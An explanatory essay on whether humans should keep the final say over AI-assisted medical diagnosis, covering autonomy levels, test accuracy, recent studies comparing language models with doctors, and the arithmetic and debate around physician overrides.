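# Keeping humans in the loop for medical AI decisions: autonomy, dignity and the limits of delegating diagnosis to machines

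## What it means for a human to make the final decision

Doctors increasingly diagnose patients with help from artificial intelligence (AI) software, which finds patterns in a large number of past cases and uses them to estimate what is wrong with a new patient. Hospitals that use such software usually keep a "human in the loop", meaning that the software's output takes effect only after a person has approved it in the individual case. If the output takes effect without that approval, the hospital has delegated the decision to the machine.

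A final decision is one that takes effect unless someone reopens it. Doctors, patients and machines can all make such decisions, sometimes during the same illness. For a long time, leaving the final decision to a human needed little defense, because machines were clearly worse at diagnosis than the people checking them. On many tests, machines now do as well as doctors or better. Whether a human should still make the final decision depends on which human, and on whether the decision is about what is wrong with the patient or what to do next.

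### One patient, from symptom to treatment

The US National Academies' report *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes diagnosis as a cycle. The clinician gathers information, interprets it, forms a working diagnosis, and decides whether that is enough to act on. If it isn't, the clinician repeats the cycle. A hypothetical patient shows where a machine can enter this cycle. She is a 62-year-old former smoker who has had a cough for seven weeks.

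A patient makes the first judgement herself when she decides whether her cough is worth a visit. A symptom-checking app could advise her. A triage system at the clinic could go further and determine how soon she gets an appointment.

The doctor then takes a history, asking about blood, weight loss and medicines, and examines the patient's chest. A machine could suggest questions the doctor has forgotten, or it could conduct the whole interview, in which case it also determines which questions go unasked. From the answers the doctor draws up a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. For this patient, it might include a lingering infection, asthma, acid reflux, a side effect of a blood-pressure drug and lung cancer. Software can add to the list or rank it. If the software drops a condition and nobody looks for that condition again, the software has made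 a decision.

Tests narrow the list of possible diagnoses, starting with a chest X-ray. If it shows a spot, a CT scan gives a more detailed picture, and a doctor may then take a biopsy, a small tissue sample for laboratory testing. A machine can recommend or order any of these tests. It can also read the X-ray, either marking the spot for a radiologist or issuing a report that no radiologist has seen.

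When one or two possible diagnoses remain, the doctor checks whether the leading one explains the symptoms and fits the rest of the patient's circumstances. The National Academies consider this check particularly important before a risky test or treatment. At this point, a machine could offer a probability or enter the diagnosis in the patient's record itself. The last step is management, which could be surgery, radiotherapy, another scan in three months, or nothing. A machine could recommend one of these options or go ahead and book the operating theatre.

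Diagnosis and management are harder to separate than this sequence suggests. Doctors do not need certainty before they treat. They weigh how sure they are, what good or harm the treatment could do, and the burden of more testing on the patient, including delay. The National Academies recount a 1983 decision analysis about a 90-year-old practising lawyer with a new 1.5-centimetre lung nodule. The risk of dying from a biopsy was high enough, and cancer was likely enough, that the radiation oncologists felt comfortable treating the lawyer for suspected cancer without one. Their decision to stop looking for a diagnosis was also a management decision. Anyone who proposes to leave diagnosis to machines and management to people has to say whether a machine or a person would make that decision.

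### Sensitivity, specificity and the threshold

It takes more than one number to describe how often a machine is right. Suppose a machine reads the X-rays of 1,000 people with coughs like hers, and 50 of them turn out to have lung cancer. The counts below are invented.

| | Machine flags the X-ray | Machine does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| No lung cancer | 95 | 855 | 950 |
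| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, here 45 of 50, or 90 percent. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears, here 855 of 950, also 90 percent. Once the machine flags her X-ray, the woman most wants to know how likely she is to have cancer, and neither figure is that probability. Of the 140 people flagged, 45 have cancer, so her chance is about one in three. That chance also depends on how common cancer is in the group tested. If only 10 people in 1,000 had cancer, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 9 true alarms and 99 false ones. Clinicians do get this wrong. The National Academies cite research on cases where a low-risk patient's false positive on an HIV screening test was mistaken for a real infection.

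Many such machines produce an estimated probability rather than a yes or a no, and a decision threshold determines whether that probability leads to action. The patient gets a test, a label or a treatment only if the estimate is above the threshold. Suppose the machine puts the woman's chance of cancer at 12 percent. She gets a CT scan if the threshold is 10 percent, but is sent home if it is 15 percent.

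Lowering the threshold for all 1,000 people might raise the number of cancers caught from 45 to 49 and the number of false alarms from 95 to 285. The software and its estimates would not change. Four more people would learn early that they had cancer, and 190 more people without cancer would have a scan. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how bad one thinks each kind of mistake is.

### Five levels between advice and autonomy

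Software can do more than advise without making the final decision. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), a viewpoint article published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* (JMIR) in November 2026, divides the range between advising and deciding into a "clinical autonomy gradient" of five levels. The table takes the names of the levels from the article, but its examples are illustrations that continue the woman's case.

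| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The system finds the current guideline on lung nodules and her X-ray from four years ago. The doctor interprets both. |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | The system estimates a 12 percent chance of cancer and recommends a CT scan. The doctor orders one or does not. |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | The system fills in the CT order, ready to send. Nothing goes out until the doctor approves it. |
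| A3 | Bounded delegated action | The hospital has permitted the system to order CT scans for adults whose estimated risk exceeds 10 percent. It sends her order itself. |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | The system follows the nodule for two years, sets and changes the interval between scans, and refers her to a surgeon if it grows. |

The level depends on whether the machine has authority to carry out the action and whether a human must authorise it in the particular case. Liu and Liu assign a level to each pairing of a task and an action in a given workflow, so one product can have several levels at once. The same program might report plainly normal X-rays on its own (A3), draft CT orders for a doctor to approve (A2) and offer an opinion on a doubtful shadow (A1). The level does not measure skill. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*,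 which sets out a similar scale, notes that a highly capable system still has little delegated authority if a clinician must approve each action first.

At A1 the machine's advice has no effect unless the doctor acts on it. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) explains that hospitals can show the doctor this advice either from the start or only after the doctor has reviewed the case. At A2 the machine prepares the action itself, which then needs only approval to be carried out. Liu and Liu require that approval to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. A doctor who signs thirty prepared orders without opening them gives explicit approval, but that approval is hardly informed.

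A2 is the last level at which a doctor approves each case. If the doctor is at lunch, an A2 order waits for approval, while an A3 order goes to the scanner without it. Sheridan's older scale of ten autonomy levels, which *Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare* summarises, has a similar step. At level 5 the system carries out its preferred action if the user approves, and at level 6 the user has a set time to veto it. The difference can look slight from outside, because on a quiet day both levels might send the same patients for the same scans. On a busy day the results differ, because when the doctor does nothing, the system stops at level 5 but proceeds at level 6. On Liu and Liu's definition, a veto window would count as delegation, because a doctor who stays silent has not authorised the action.

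At A3, someone at the hospital has still set the limits within which the machine acts. Liu and Liu want the hospital to write those limits down, tie the machine's authority to local evidence, and suspend or downgrade that authority when the conditions for it no longer hold. A doctor who hears about the woman's CT order can still override it. But the hospital gave its permission in advance for a class of patients, and the machine's decision about this patient is final unless somebody finds a reason to reopen it.

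The gradient is a new proposal. Liu and Liu apply it to documented systems and hypothetical cases, and they state that this does not establish that delegated action is safe. They leave independent evaluators to test whether different assessors would give the same system the same level. They also do not assume that hospitals should move to higher levels, and A1 or A2 may remain appropriate. A few screening systems already issue results on their own, but according to *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, agentic systems (those that carry out multi-step tasks) still work largely under human supervision.

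### Which human, and a say over what

The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) calls human-in-the-loop "widely endorsed but poorly defined" in its *Proposed Policy Positions*. AMIA's chart *AI Supports Better Decisions. Humans remain responsible* sets out a common refinement. A human in the loop approves before anything happens, a human on the loop supervises and steps in if needed, and with a human out of the loop, the machine acts without review. These categories specify when a person is involved, but not who that person is or what they have authority over. People use "human in the loop" for a clinician's final say over the machine, a patient's final say over their own care, and an institution's supervision of the system.

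When medical associations call for a human to make the final decision, they usually mean the clinician. The American Medical Association (AMA) wants physicians to review and validate AI outputs and regards their expertise as irreplaceable. Many doctors agree. *Studying the Potential Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Physician Autonomy* (Grosser, Düvel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed seven qualitative studies, and in three of them participants agreed that physicians should remain the final authority in clinical decisions. Only one of the seven had specifically recruited people with experience of medical AI, while the others used vignettes or videos of possible systems, so many of the doctors may never have used the tools they were asked about. Doctors' wish to keep their authority is also weak evidence that patients do better when doctors make the final decision.

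The patient has the final say over her care, but not over the diagnosis. The woman with the cough can refuse the biopsy, prefer radiotherapy to surgery, or ask not to hear the result, but she can't decide whether the spot is cancer. Bisson, Voelker and colleagues (2026), in *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents*, imagine a 67-year-old with metastatic pancreatic cancer who has exhausted two lines of therapy and clearly wants aggressive treatment whatever the prognosis. The AI agent managing the case recommends palliative care instead. If an oncologist then approved that recommendation, a human would be in the loop and the patient would still not get the treatment they asked for. Clinician approval is therefore not enough, and Bisson and colleagues' wider rule lets a practitioner, the patient or a proxy reject the machine's decision. Even then,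 the patient might not get the treatment, because in ordinary medical ethics a competent patient may refuse almost any treatment but may not oblige a doctor to give one that the doctor believes will do more harm than good.

Institutional supervision covers the system as a whole. AMIA divides human-in-the-loop oversight into a design loop, a clinical loop, a governance loop (who approves a tool, and on what evidence) and a learning loop (who monitors its performance afterwards). Only the clinical loop covers decisions about particular patients. AMIA adds the other three because doctors are trained in medicine, not computation, and may be unable to detect faults in the output they are required to review. The AMA has moved partly in the same direction. In its October 2026 framework for agentic AI, which Kallur summarises in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, the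 AMA asks providers to define the "human or institutional oversight" a system needs and allows a machine's authority to change as evidence about its performance comes in.

Any of these can be present without the others. A doctor who overrules the machine and presses the woman into a biopsy she does not want keeps the clinician's final say but overrides hers. If the machine orders the CT scan by itself and she declines to go, no clinician has approved anything, but her authority is intact. A hospital that audits its X-ray software every month and switches it off after a bad quarter has real control over the software, but a doctor may never have looked at her X-ray.

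### The patient's autonomy and the doctor's

Patient autonomy is a competent patient's authority over their own care, including the authority to choose unwisely. In shared decision-making, the usual way of respecting that authority, the clinician contributes medical knowledge, the patient contributes values, and they decide together. Paternalism means overriding or bypassing a person's wishes for their own good. Funer and Wiesing (2024) warn in *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* that AI can lead to paternalism when a clinician carries out its recommendation against the patient's preferences. Dignity is a person's standing as someone owed respect, which is separate from any interest in a good outcome. A patient who received the right treatment could still object, on grounds of dignity, to how the people around her reached the decision.

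Doctors also speak of their own autonomy, which differs from the patient's. Grosser and colleagues work with a list of components that ranges from control over diagnosis and treatment to choice of specialty and control over earnings. Funer and Wiesing are concerned with the narrower idea of professional autonomy, the physician's freedom to judge what is medically indicated for a particular patient and to propose it. This freedom is justified only because guidelines cannot cover every case, and a doctor needs room to depart from them when a patient is an exception. Patients may decide against good reasons, even arbitrarily, because the life in question is their own, but doctors may not.

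Funer and Wiesing argue that medicine may limit a doctor's discretion if something else serves the patient's well-being and wishes better. In their view, doctors who demonstrably make better decisions for their patients with AI support than without it have no right to ignore it, though they may still depart from a recommendation when they have arguments that it is wrong for the individual patient. Funer and Wiesing nonetheless hold that the decision-maker must remain human, the physician together with the patient. But on their account, the physician's claim to decide depends on results in a way that the patient's does not. The woman keeps her right to refuse a biopsy however good a machine becomes at reading X-rays, while her doctor might lose the right to overrule the machine. This raises the question of what would justify giving a human the last word if the machine is right more often.

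## How machines now compare with doctors at diagnosis

Much of the recent evidence that machines diagnose more accurately than doctors comes from three studies published in *Science* and *Nature* in 2026. In each study, researchers gave a machine and a group of doctors the same cases, and the machine named the right disease more often. But the cases came from hospital records and a medical journal, so the doctors could not talk to or examine the patients, and they lacked much else that they would have had in a clinic.

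### An OpenAI model and 76 emergency patients

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested the o1 series of large language models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. A large language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to respond to what a user types. The o1 models also work through a problem in steps before they answer.

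One of the experiments used real patients from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues picked the patients at random from those admitted through the emergency department, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024). For each of 76 patients, o1 and two internists (specialists in general adult medicine) received the text in the patient's record at three points and listed up to five possible diagnoses each time. Two other internists, who did not know which lists came from the machine, scored the lists from 0 to 5. A list succeeded if it contained the exact diagnosis or something very close to it.

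| Information available | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage nurse's notes | 67.1% (51 patients) | 55.3% (42) | 50.0% (38) |
| Emergency doctor's notes | 72.4% (55) | 61.8% (47) | 52.6% (40) |
| Notes on admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% (62) | 78.9% (60) | 69.7% (53) |

The 67 percent at triage counts every patient for whom the right answer, or a near miss, was anywhere on o1's list, not only those it diagnosed correctly. The machine's lead was widest when the least information was available. By the time of admission, it was ahead of the better doctor by two patients, and Brodeur and colleagues found statistically significant differences only at the first two stages.

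The later rows are harder to interpret because the notes included the emergency doctor's reasoning and, on admission, the ward doctor's assessment and plan. o1 was therefore giving a second opinion on patients whom other doctors had already examined and assessed. The two internists had the same notes, which makes the comparison fair, but they were not emergency physicians and never saw the patients. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. Emergency doctors often need to decide who is in danger, who needs a bed and what to do at once, and they can sometimes do all of that well without the exact diagnosis.

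The paper's other experiments used written teaching cases, with mixed results. On six diagnostic cases, a preview version of o1 scored a median of 97 percent, against 74 percent for doctors with their usual reference materials, but with so few cases the difference was not statistically significant. The model also did not do significantly better than doctors at listing "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the ones that are dangerous to overlook. The word "superhuman" was removed from the paper's title before it was published in *Science*.

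The largest gap was in management. The researchers gave the preview model five written cases, each followed by questions about what to do next, and two doctors marked the answers against a scoring guide that 25 experts had helped to develop. The model's median score was 89 percent. In an earlier study of the same cases, doctors with conventional resources scored 34 percent, and doctors who could also use GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, scored 41 percent. A difference this large is unlikely to be luck, even with five cases. But the scores measure only how many of the experts' recommended steps each answer contained, and the guide could not account for what a particular patient would have wanted.

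### Machines that choose their own questions and tests

In those experiments somebody else had already decided what to ask the patient and which tests to run, but in the other two studies the machine made those decisions.

MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action) works inside a simulated hospital record system and runs on two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the preview version of o1. According to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*, it interviews a patient, orders laboratory tests and scans, interprets the results and writes a treatment plan, choosing from more than 85,000 options. The cases came from real emergency records, but a second AI program played the patient and could share only what was in the record. MIRA reached the recorded diagnosis in 87.8 percent of 311 cases. Four experienced specialists reached it 78.1 percent of the time, and a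 mixed team of specialists and trainee doctors did so 71.1 percent of the time.

These doctors are a better comparison than those in most such studies, but the cases covered only eight disease categories. MIRA's lead probably varied across those categories, since pharmaphorum's *AI agents can beat doctors in clinical decision-making* describes its accuracy as similar to the doctors' overall and better for some conditions, notably pancreatitis. TU Dresden (2026) quotes an official at Dresden's university hospital who also credits MIRA with treatment decisions that follow clinical guidelines, though nobody received those treatments. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026), Alfonso Valencia of the Barcelona National Supercomputing Centre classes MIRA as a research development, not a system that hospitals use.

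Microsoft's system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), has a single language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses and another picks tests. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the last checks the panel's work for consistency. The panel then asks a question, orders a test or commits to a diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the system's first test, on 304 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes such cases because they are difficult and instructive. A second language model held the full case file and revealed a finding only when the panel or a human doctor asked for it.

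In that first test, the most accurate version of MAI-DxO diagnosed 85.5 percent of cases correctly. The 21 doctors, all generalists, averaged 20 percent on the 56 most recent cases, but they worked without online help, as few doctors would on a baffling case. The researchers had barred them from using search engines, language models and every other online source of medical information, partly because the answers were online.

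The peer-reviewed version, published in October 2026, used a fairer comparison. According to Mediafax's *Microsoft a dezvoltat un AI care pune diagnostice pas cu pas*, doctors scored about 22 percent without textbooks and online resources and 36 percent with them. MAI-DxO scored 83 percent, so these resources closed less than a quarter of the gap. The researchers also added 325 emergency cases. *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026) reports that the machine scored 80.3 percent on these cases and the doctors 46.8 percent. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. That is true of the journal cases, but on the emergency cases it was about 1.7 times as accurate.

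The doctors still had no colleagues to consult. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* points out that no specialists took part, although cases like the journal's normally go to specialists or whole teams. Nori and colleagues ask whether the right comparison is with one physician or a hospital team. MAI-DxO clearly beat generalists working alone, but on cases they would usually refer to someone else.

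### Who decides what the right answer was

All of these percentages measure agreement with a reference answer. A biopsy or a specific blood test sometimes settles that answer, but often it is another expert judgement.

For each of the 76 Boston patients, two internists read the entire record, including later visits, agreed on a final diagnosis and then graded the lists. They could rarely tell whether a list came from a machine or a doctor, so they had little opportunity to favour either. But if they had missed something in the record, a doctor who correctly suspected it would have lost marks. The grading was also subjective. Before discussing their differences, the internists gave the same score to only 54 percent of the lists. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.51.

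Reference diagnoses can themselves be wrong. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians reviewed 71 of Microsoft's emergency cases and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13, or 18 percent. Some corrections may have been small, and the 71 cases may not be typical. But if 18 of every 100 recorded diagnoses were wrong, a doctor who was right about all 100 patients would score 82 against the uncorrected record, and a machine that repeated some of the record's mistakes could score higher. This matters for MIRA because its score is the share of cases in which it agreed with the recorded diagnosis.

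Nori and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to grade whether each diagnosis was close enough to the reference that the patient's management would stay largely the same. In the main results, MAI-DxO also ran on o3, so the grading might have favoured it. To check this, the researchers had doctors regrade 112 answers. The doctors disagreed with o3 on five, and in four of those they thought it had been too strict, so the grading probably didn't produce the gap.

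Using an expert panel's conclusion as the reference answer also limits what a test can show. The test can show that a machine agrees with the panel more often than a single doctor does, but not that the machine is better than the panel, because every disagreement counts against the machine. Showing that would take evidence independent of the panel's opinion, such as a later biopsy, an autopsy or the course of the illness. The two internists in Boston had some of this evidence from the follow-up visits.

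### What a written case leaves out

Before a machine that reads only text could diagnose the woman with the seven-week cough, someone would have to write up her case. Brodeur and colleagues stress that their study covers only text, while doctors also use what they see and hear, including how distressed a patient is. When a written case mentions a crackle at the base of the left lung, a doctor has already listened to the chest and recognised the sound. A machine that gets the diagnosis right has relied on that examination.

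Newer models can process more than text. In *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making*, Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier (2026) tested one in a medical simulation with sound and images, and compared it with more than 14,000 attempts by medical students and with one expert emergency physician. The model stabilised its virtual patients and solved complex cases in real time. However, the test covered only four scenarios, and a simulation can show only the signs that its designers included.

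Real records also have gaps, as when a patient forgets the name of a drug or the scanner is booked until Thursday. When the machine or a doctor asked for a test that the original case report did not mention, Microsoft's simulation made up a result that fitted the rest of the case. Nori and colleagues had a good reason for this, because answering "not available" would have hinted that the test was the wrong one to order. But the made-up results meant that neither the machine nor the doctors had to decide what to do without the test.

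The most important omission from the journal cases may be healthy people. None of the cases involved a patient who was well or had a harmless condition, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false positives. In the earlier example of 1,000 people with coughs, 950 did not have lung cancer. A test built like the journal cases would include only the other 50. It could show how often a machine finds serious disease, but not how often it would recommend a biopsy for someone with a lingering cold. The emergency cases don't fill this gap, because those patients were ill enough for the hospital to admit.

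A machine can gain accuracy by ordering more tests, which makes false alarms a concern. In the 2025 study, tests and visits cost an estimated $7,850 per case for o3 on its own, compared with $2,963 for the doctors. One version of MAI-DxO was about as accurate as o3 for $2,396, so designers can limit the extra testing. In eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, Brodeur warns that a model might get the top diagnosis right and still suggest unnecessary tests that could harm the patient.

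All the emergency patients in the three studies also came from one hospital. Microsoft's cases come from *MIMIC-IV-ED*, a database that Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) built from emergency visits to Beth Israel Deaconess between 2011 and 2019. MIRA's come from a related database of the same hospital's records, and Brodeur's patients were treated there too. The results may not carry over to a rural clinic, or to a country where tuberculosis is a common cause of a long cough. They also provide little evidence about small groups of patients. If a group makes up one in twenty of the hospital's patients, a sample of 76 would include about four of them, far too few to show whether the machine works less well for them.

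None of the three studies measured whether patients got better. A correct diagnosis helps only if it comes in time to change the patient's care. Some trials follow patients, including MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening, and one in Kenya, but they tested AI working alongside clinicians. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO directly. That study has no results yet, according to Libnanews.

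### What happens when patients ask the questions

Ordinary people using a chatbot can score far below the model itself, as Bean, Payne and colleagues showed in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026). They gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom descriptions of medical problems and asked what the condition might be and what kind of care to seek, from looking after it at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants could consult one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

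When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases, no better than the control group. Participants left out important details, and the models mixed good suggestions with bad ones, leaving participants to choose between them.

A model's diagnostic score covers only one step in a longer process. The patient has to mention the right facts, the model has to recognise what they mean, and the patient has to pick the right advice out of the answer and follow it. A woman with a cough might type that she has had it for weeks but not think to add that she used to smoke. Suppose, with invented figures, that patients mention the crucial fact 80 percent of the time, the model gets the diagnosis right in 95 percent of those cases, and patients pick that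 diagnosis out of the answer 60 percent of the time. Only about 46 percent would come away with the right diagnosis.

Even when working alone, the models in this study chose the right kind of care in just 56.3 percent of cases, compared with 95 percent for naming the condition. That is well below the 89 percent for management plans in Brodeur's study, although the models and tasks were different. Bean and colleagues also found that tests with simulated patients did not predict the failures they saw with real people. Both MIRA and MAI-DxO got their information from simulated sources, so their scores could also fall when real patients answer the questions.

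### Where machines are ahead, and where nobody knows

Most of these studies tested models that are old for this field. OpenAI released the o1 models in late 2024, and the three chatbots in the public study date from the same year. Newer models will probably do better on written cases, but a later release is not always better. According to Punto Informatico, GPT-5 on its own correctly diagnosed 78.9 percent of the journal cases, while the more recent GPT-5.5 on its own diagnosed 72 percent. When MAI-DxO directed GPT-5.5, the figure was almost 87 percent. A hospital would therefore need to test the exact system it plans to use, and retest it after an update.

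There is already strong evidence that the best systems, given a written account of a difficult illness, name the disease more often than a generalist working alone. The gap is too large for lenient marking or the doctors' lack of textbooks to explain. The systems can probably also give a better second opinion than many doctors from early emergency notes, and draw up a more complete management plan for a written case. The first of these claims rests on 76 patients at one hospital and the second on five written cases, so both results need to be replicated elsewhere.

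There is much less reason to think that a machine would do better than the doctors who now see patients in person, with colleagues nearby to consult, when most of those patients have nothing seriously wrong. These studies did not test that. They give the woman's doctor a good reason to have a language model read her notes and suggest diagnoses that might be missing from the list, but they do not show that relying on the model to send her home without a scan would be safe.

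## Whether a doctor's check improves the machine's decision

The usual reason for having a doctor approve a machine's answer is that the doctor will catch its mistakes. Specialists in medical computing have long expected a person and a computer together to outperform either alone, an idea they call the fundamental theorem of informatics. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) cites contrary results, in which AI systems alone did better on some complex reasoning tasks than people who had access to the same systems. A doctor's review improves accuracy only if the doctor corrects wrong answers more often than they replace right ones.

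### The arithmetic of overriding

Let *a* be the machine's accuracy, the share of cases it gets right. Let *c* be the share of its errors that the doctor catches and corrects, and *o* the share of its correct answers that the doctor wrongly overrides. The machine gets 1 − *a* of all cases wrong, and the doctor rescues *c*(1 − *a*) of them. It gets *a* right, and the doctor spoils *oa* of those. So:

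final accuracy = *a* + *c*(1 − *a*) − *oa*

Suppose the machine is right 90 percent of the time, and the doctor catches 30 percent of its errors and wrongly overrides 5 percent of its correct answers. Of 1,000 patients, the machine gets 900 right and 100 wrong. The doctor corrects 30 of the wrong answers but changes 45 of the right ones to wrong, which leaves 885 correct. The review therefore lowers accuracy from 90 to 88.5 percent, even though the doctor leaves 95 percent of the machine's correct answers unchanged.

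The doctor's review leaves accuracy unchanged when *o* equals *c*(1 − *a*)/*a*. The table shows how this value of *o* changes as the machine improves, assuming the doctor always catches 30 percent of its errors.

| Machine's accuracy | Errors per 1,000 patients | Errors the doctor catches | Highest tolerable rate of wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 60 | 7.5% |
| 90% | 100 | 30 | 3.3% |
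| 95% | 50 | 15 | 1.6% |
| 98% | 20 | 6 | 0.6% |

A more accurate machine gives the doctor fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to override by mistake. If the machine were 98 percent accurate, a doctor who still overrode 5 percent of its correct answers would fix errors for 6 patients in 1,000 and introduce errors for 49.

A doctor can also correct a large share of the machine's errors without making the final decisions more accurate. Suppose a doctor ignores the machine and is right about 80 percent of patients, both when the machine is right and when it is wrong. This doctor corrects 80 percent of the machine's errors but also changes 20 percent of its correct answers to wrong ones. The final accuracy is 80 percent, the same as the doctor's alone, so improving on a more accurate machine requires knowing when to overrule it.

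A hospital can test for this without estimating all three numbers by following up the cases in which doctors overruled the machine and counting how often each was right. This takes time, because when a doctor cancels a biopsy, the hospital loses the quickest way to find out who was right.

The formula weights all errors equally, but some do more harm than others. Suppose the 30 errors that the doctor corrects are missed lung cancers, while the 45 that the doctor introduces send healthy people for unnecessary CT scans. Accuracy falls, but many people would accept the trade-off. If the doctor instead dismissed 45 real cancers to spare 30 people a scan, the review would do far more damage than the drop of 1.5 percentage points suggests. At these rates, review does more good than harm only if the errors the doctor corrects are, on average, more than 1.5 times as harmful as those the doctor introduces.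 For the 98 percent machine, with the same 5 percent of wrong overrides, they would have to be about eight times as harmful. Even if review passes that test, the hospital might catch the same cancers by lowering the machine's decision threshold.

### The claim that oversight will make care worse

In August 2026 four writers argued in *JAMA*, the American Medical Association's journal, that human review of AI decisions will increasingly harm patients. They were Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania; Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow there; the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla; and his son Neal Khosla. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* claims that language models already rival or outperform doctors at five tasks: gathering information, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines,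 and managing chronic disease. The four expect the gap to widen. Once a machine alone is consistently better than a doctor alone, they argue, it will also be better than the two together.

Their main evidence for that last step is a 2024 paper by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* pooled 106 experiments from several fields, at least 20 of them in medicine, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). Pairing people with the machine improved the results when people alone did better than the machine, but when the machine alone did better, adding a person made its results significantly worse.

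Emanuel and his co-authors offer two explanations. One is algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a machine's advice even after hearing that the machine is more accurate. It appears in about three quarters of studies on the subject and is strongest among highly trained experts. The other is deskilling, in which people lose a skill because they leave it to a machine. The essay also compares medicine with chess, where computers first beat the best players and then, by 2017, the best teams of players and computers. But a chess program has complete information about the board, while a machine assessing the woman with the seven-week cough may have no record that she used to smoke.

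Interviewed in *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026), Emanuel says that if a machine were right 99.9 percent of the time, doctors' changes would be more likely to introduce errors than to remove them. By the formula, he is right if doctors keep overriding at anything like their present rate. If they caught 30 percent of the machine's errors, they would still lower accuracy by spoiling more than about 3 correct answers in 10,000. But doctors might override less as the machine improves. If they stopped altogether, final accuracy would equal the machine's, and their review would waste time without making the diagnoses worse. The prediction that oversight will harm patients therefore depends on doctors continuing to override often even when the machine is almost always right.

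The authors make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). They also acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations. They expect autonomous systems to be ready for "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030.

Three of the four authors have commercial interests in the subject. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, a virtual primary-care company that uses AI. Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and was an early investor in OpenAI. According to The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with healthcare holdings. The article also objects that some coverage presented the opinion piece as new research.

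These interests don't make the argument wrong, but they are a reason to examine which evidence the authors accept. As epocrates reports, they dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet Vaccaro and colleagues searched only for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, so their evidence about human–AI teams is at least as old. How people responded to the systems of 2021 is weak evidence about how doctors will work with much better ones in 2030, even if, as the authors could answer, people change more slowly than software.

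### How Whyte, Ranji and Wachter replied

John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, objects to treating medicine as a set of separate tasks. In Owens (2026), *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, he says that performing a diagnostic test is not practising medicine, and doubts that anyone with chest pain wants a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Both points may be true even if diagnoses become less accurate when doctors override the machine. His criticism of the evidence, reported in TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, bears more directly on the essay. He objects that many of the studies were simulations, that they were not blinded, and that some do not support the thesis. Emanuel replies that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that the essay is a forecast about the next four.

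In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, the physician Sumant Ranji distinguishes processes, such as choosing the recommended test, from outcomes, such as whether the patient recovers. He draws on hospitals' attempts to improve care, which have shown that doing better on measurable processes does not necessarily produce better care. He therefore wants comparisons in real clinics before AI replaces doctors or teams of doctors and machines. His objection also applies to those teams, since a doctor's approval is itself a process, so its benefit to patients needs evidence too.

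Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, agrees that the human partner sometimes makes the result worse, but he thinks doctors do much else of value. He compares them to doormen. Automatic doors seemed likely to make doormen redundant, but doormen also take in parcels, feed pets and listen to complaints, and luxury buildings still employ them. For a doctor, the equivalent might be delivering a grim prognosis or steering a patient towards the best choice. This is a good reason to keep doctors, but they could explain a diagnosis and help the patient decide what to do about it without having authority to change the diagnosis.

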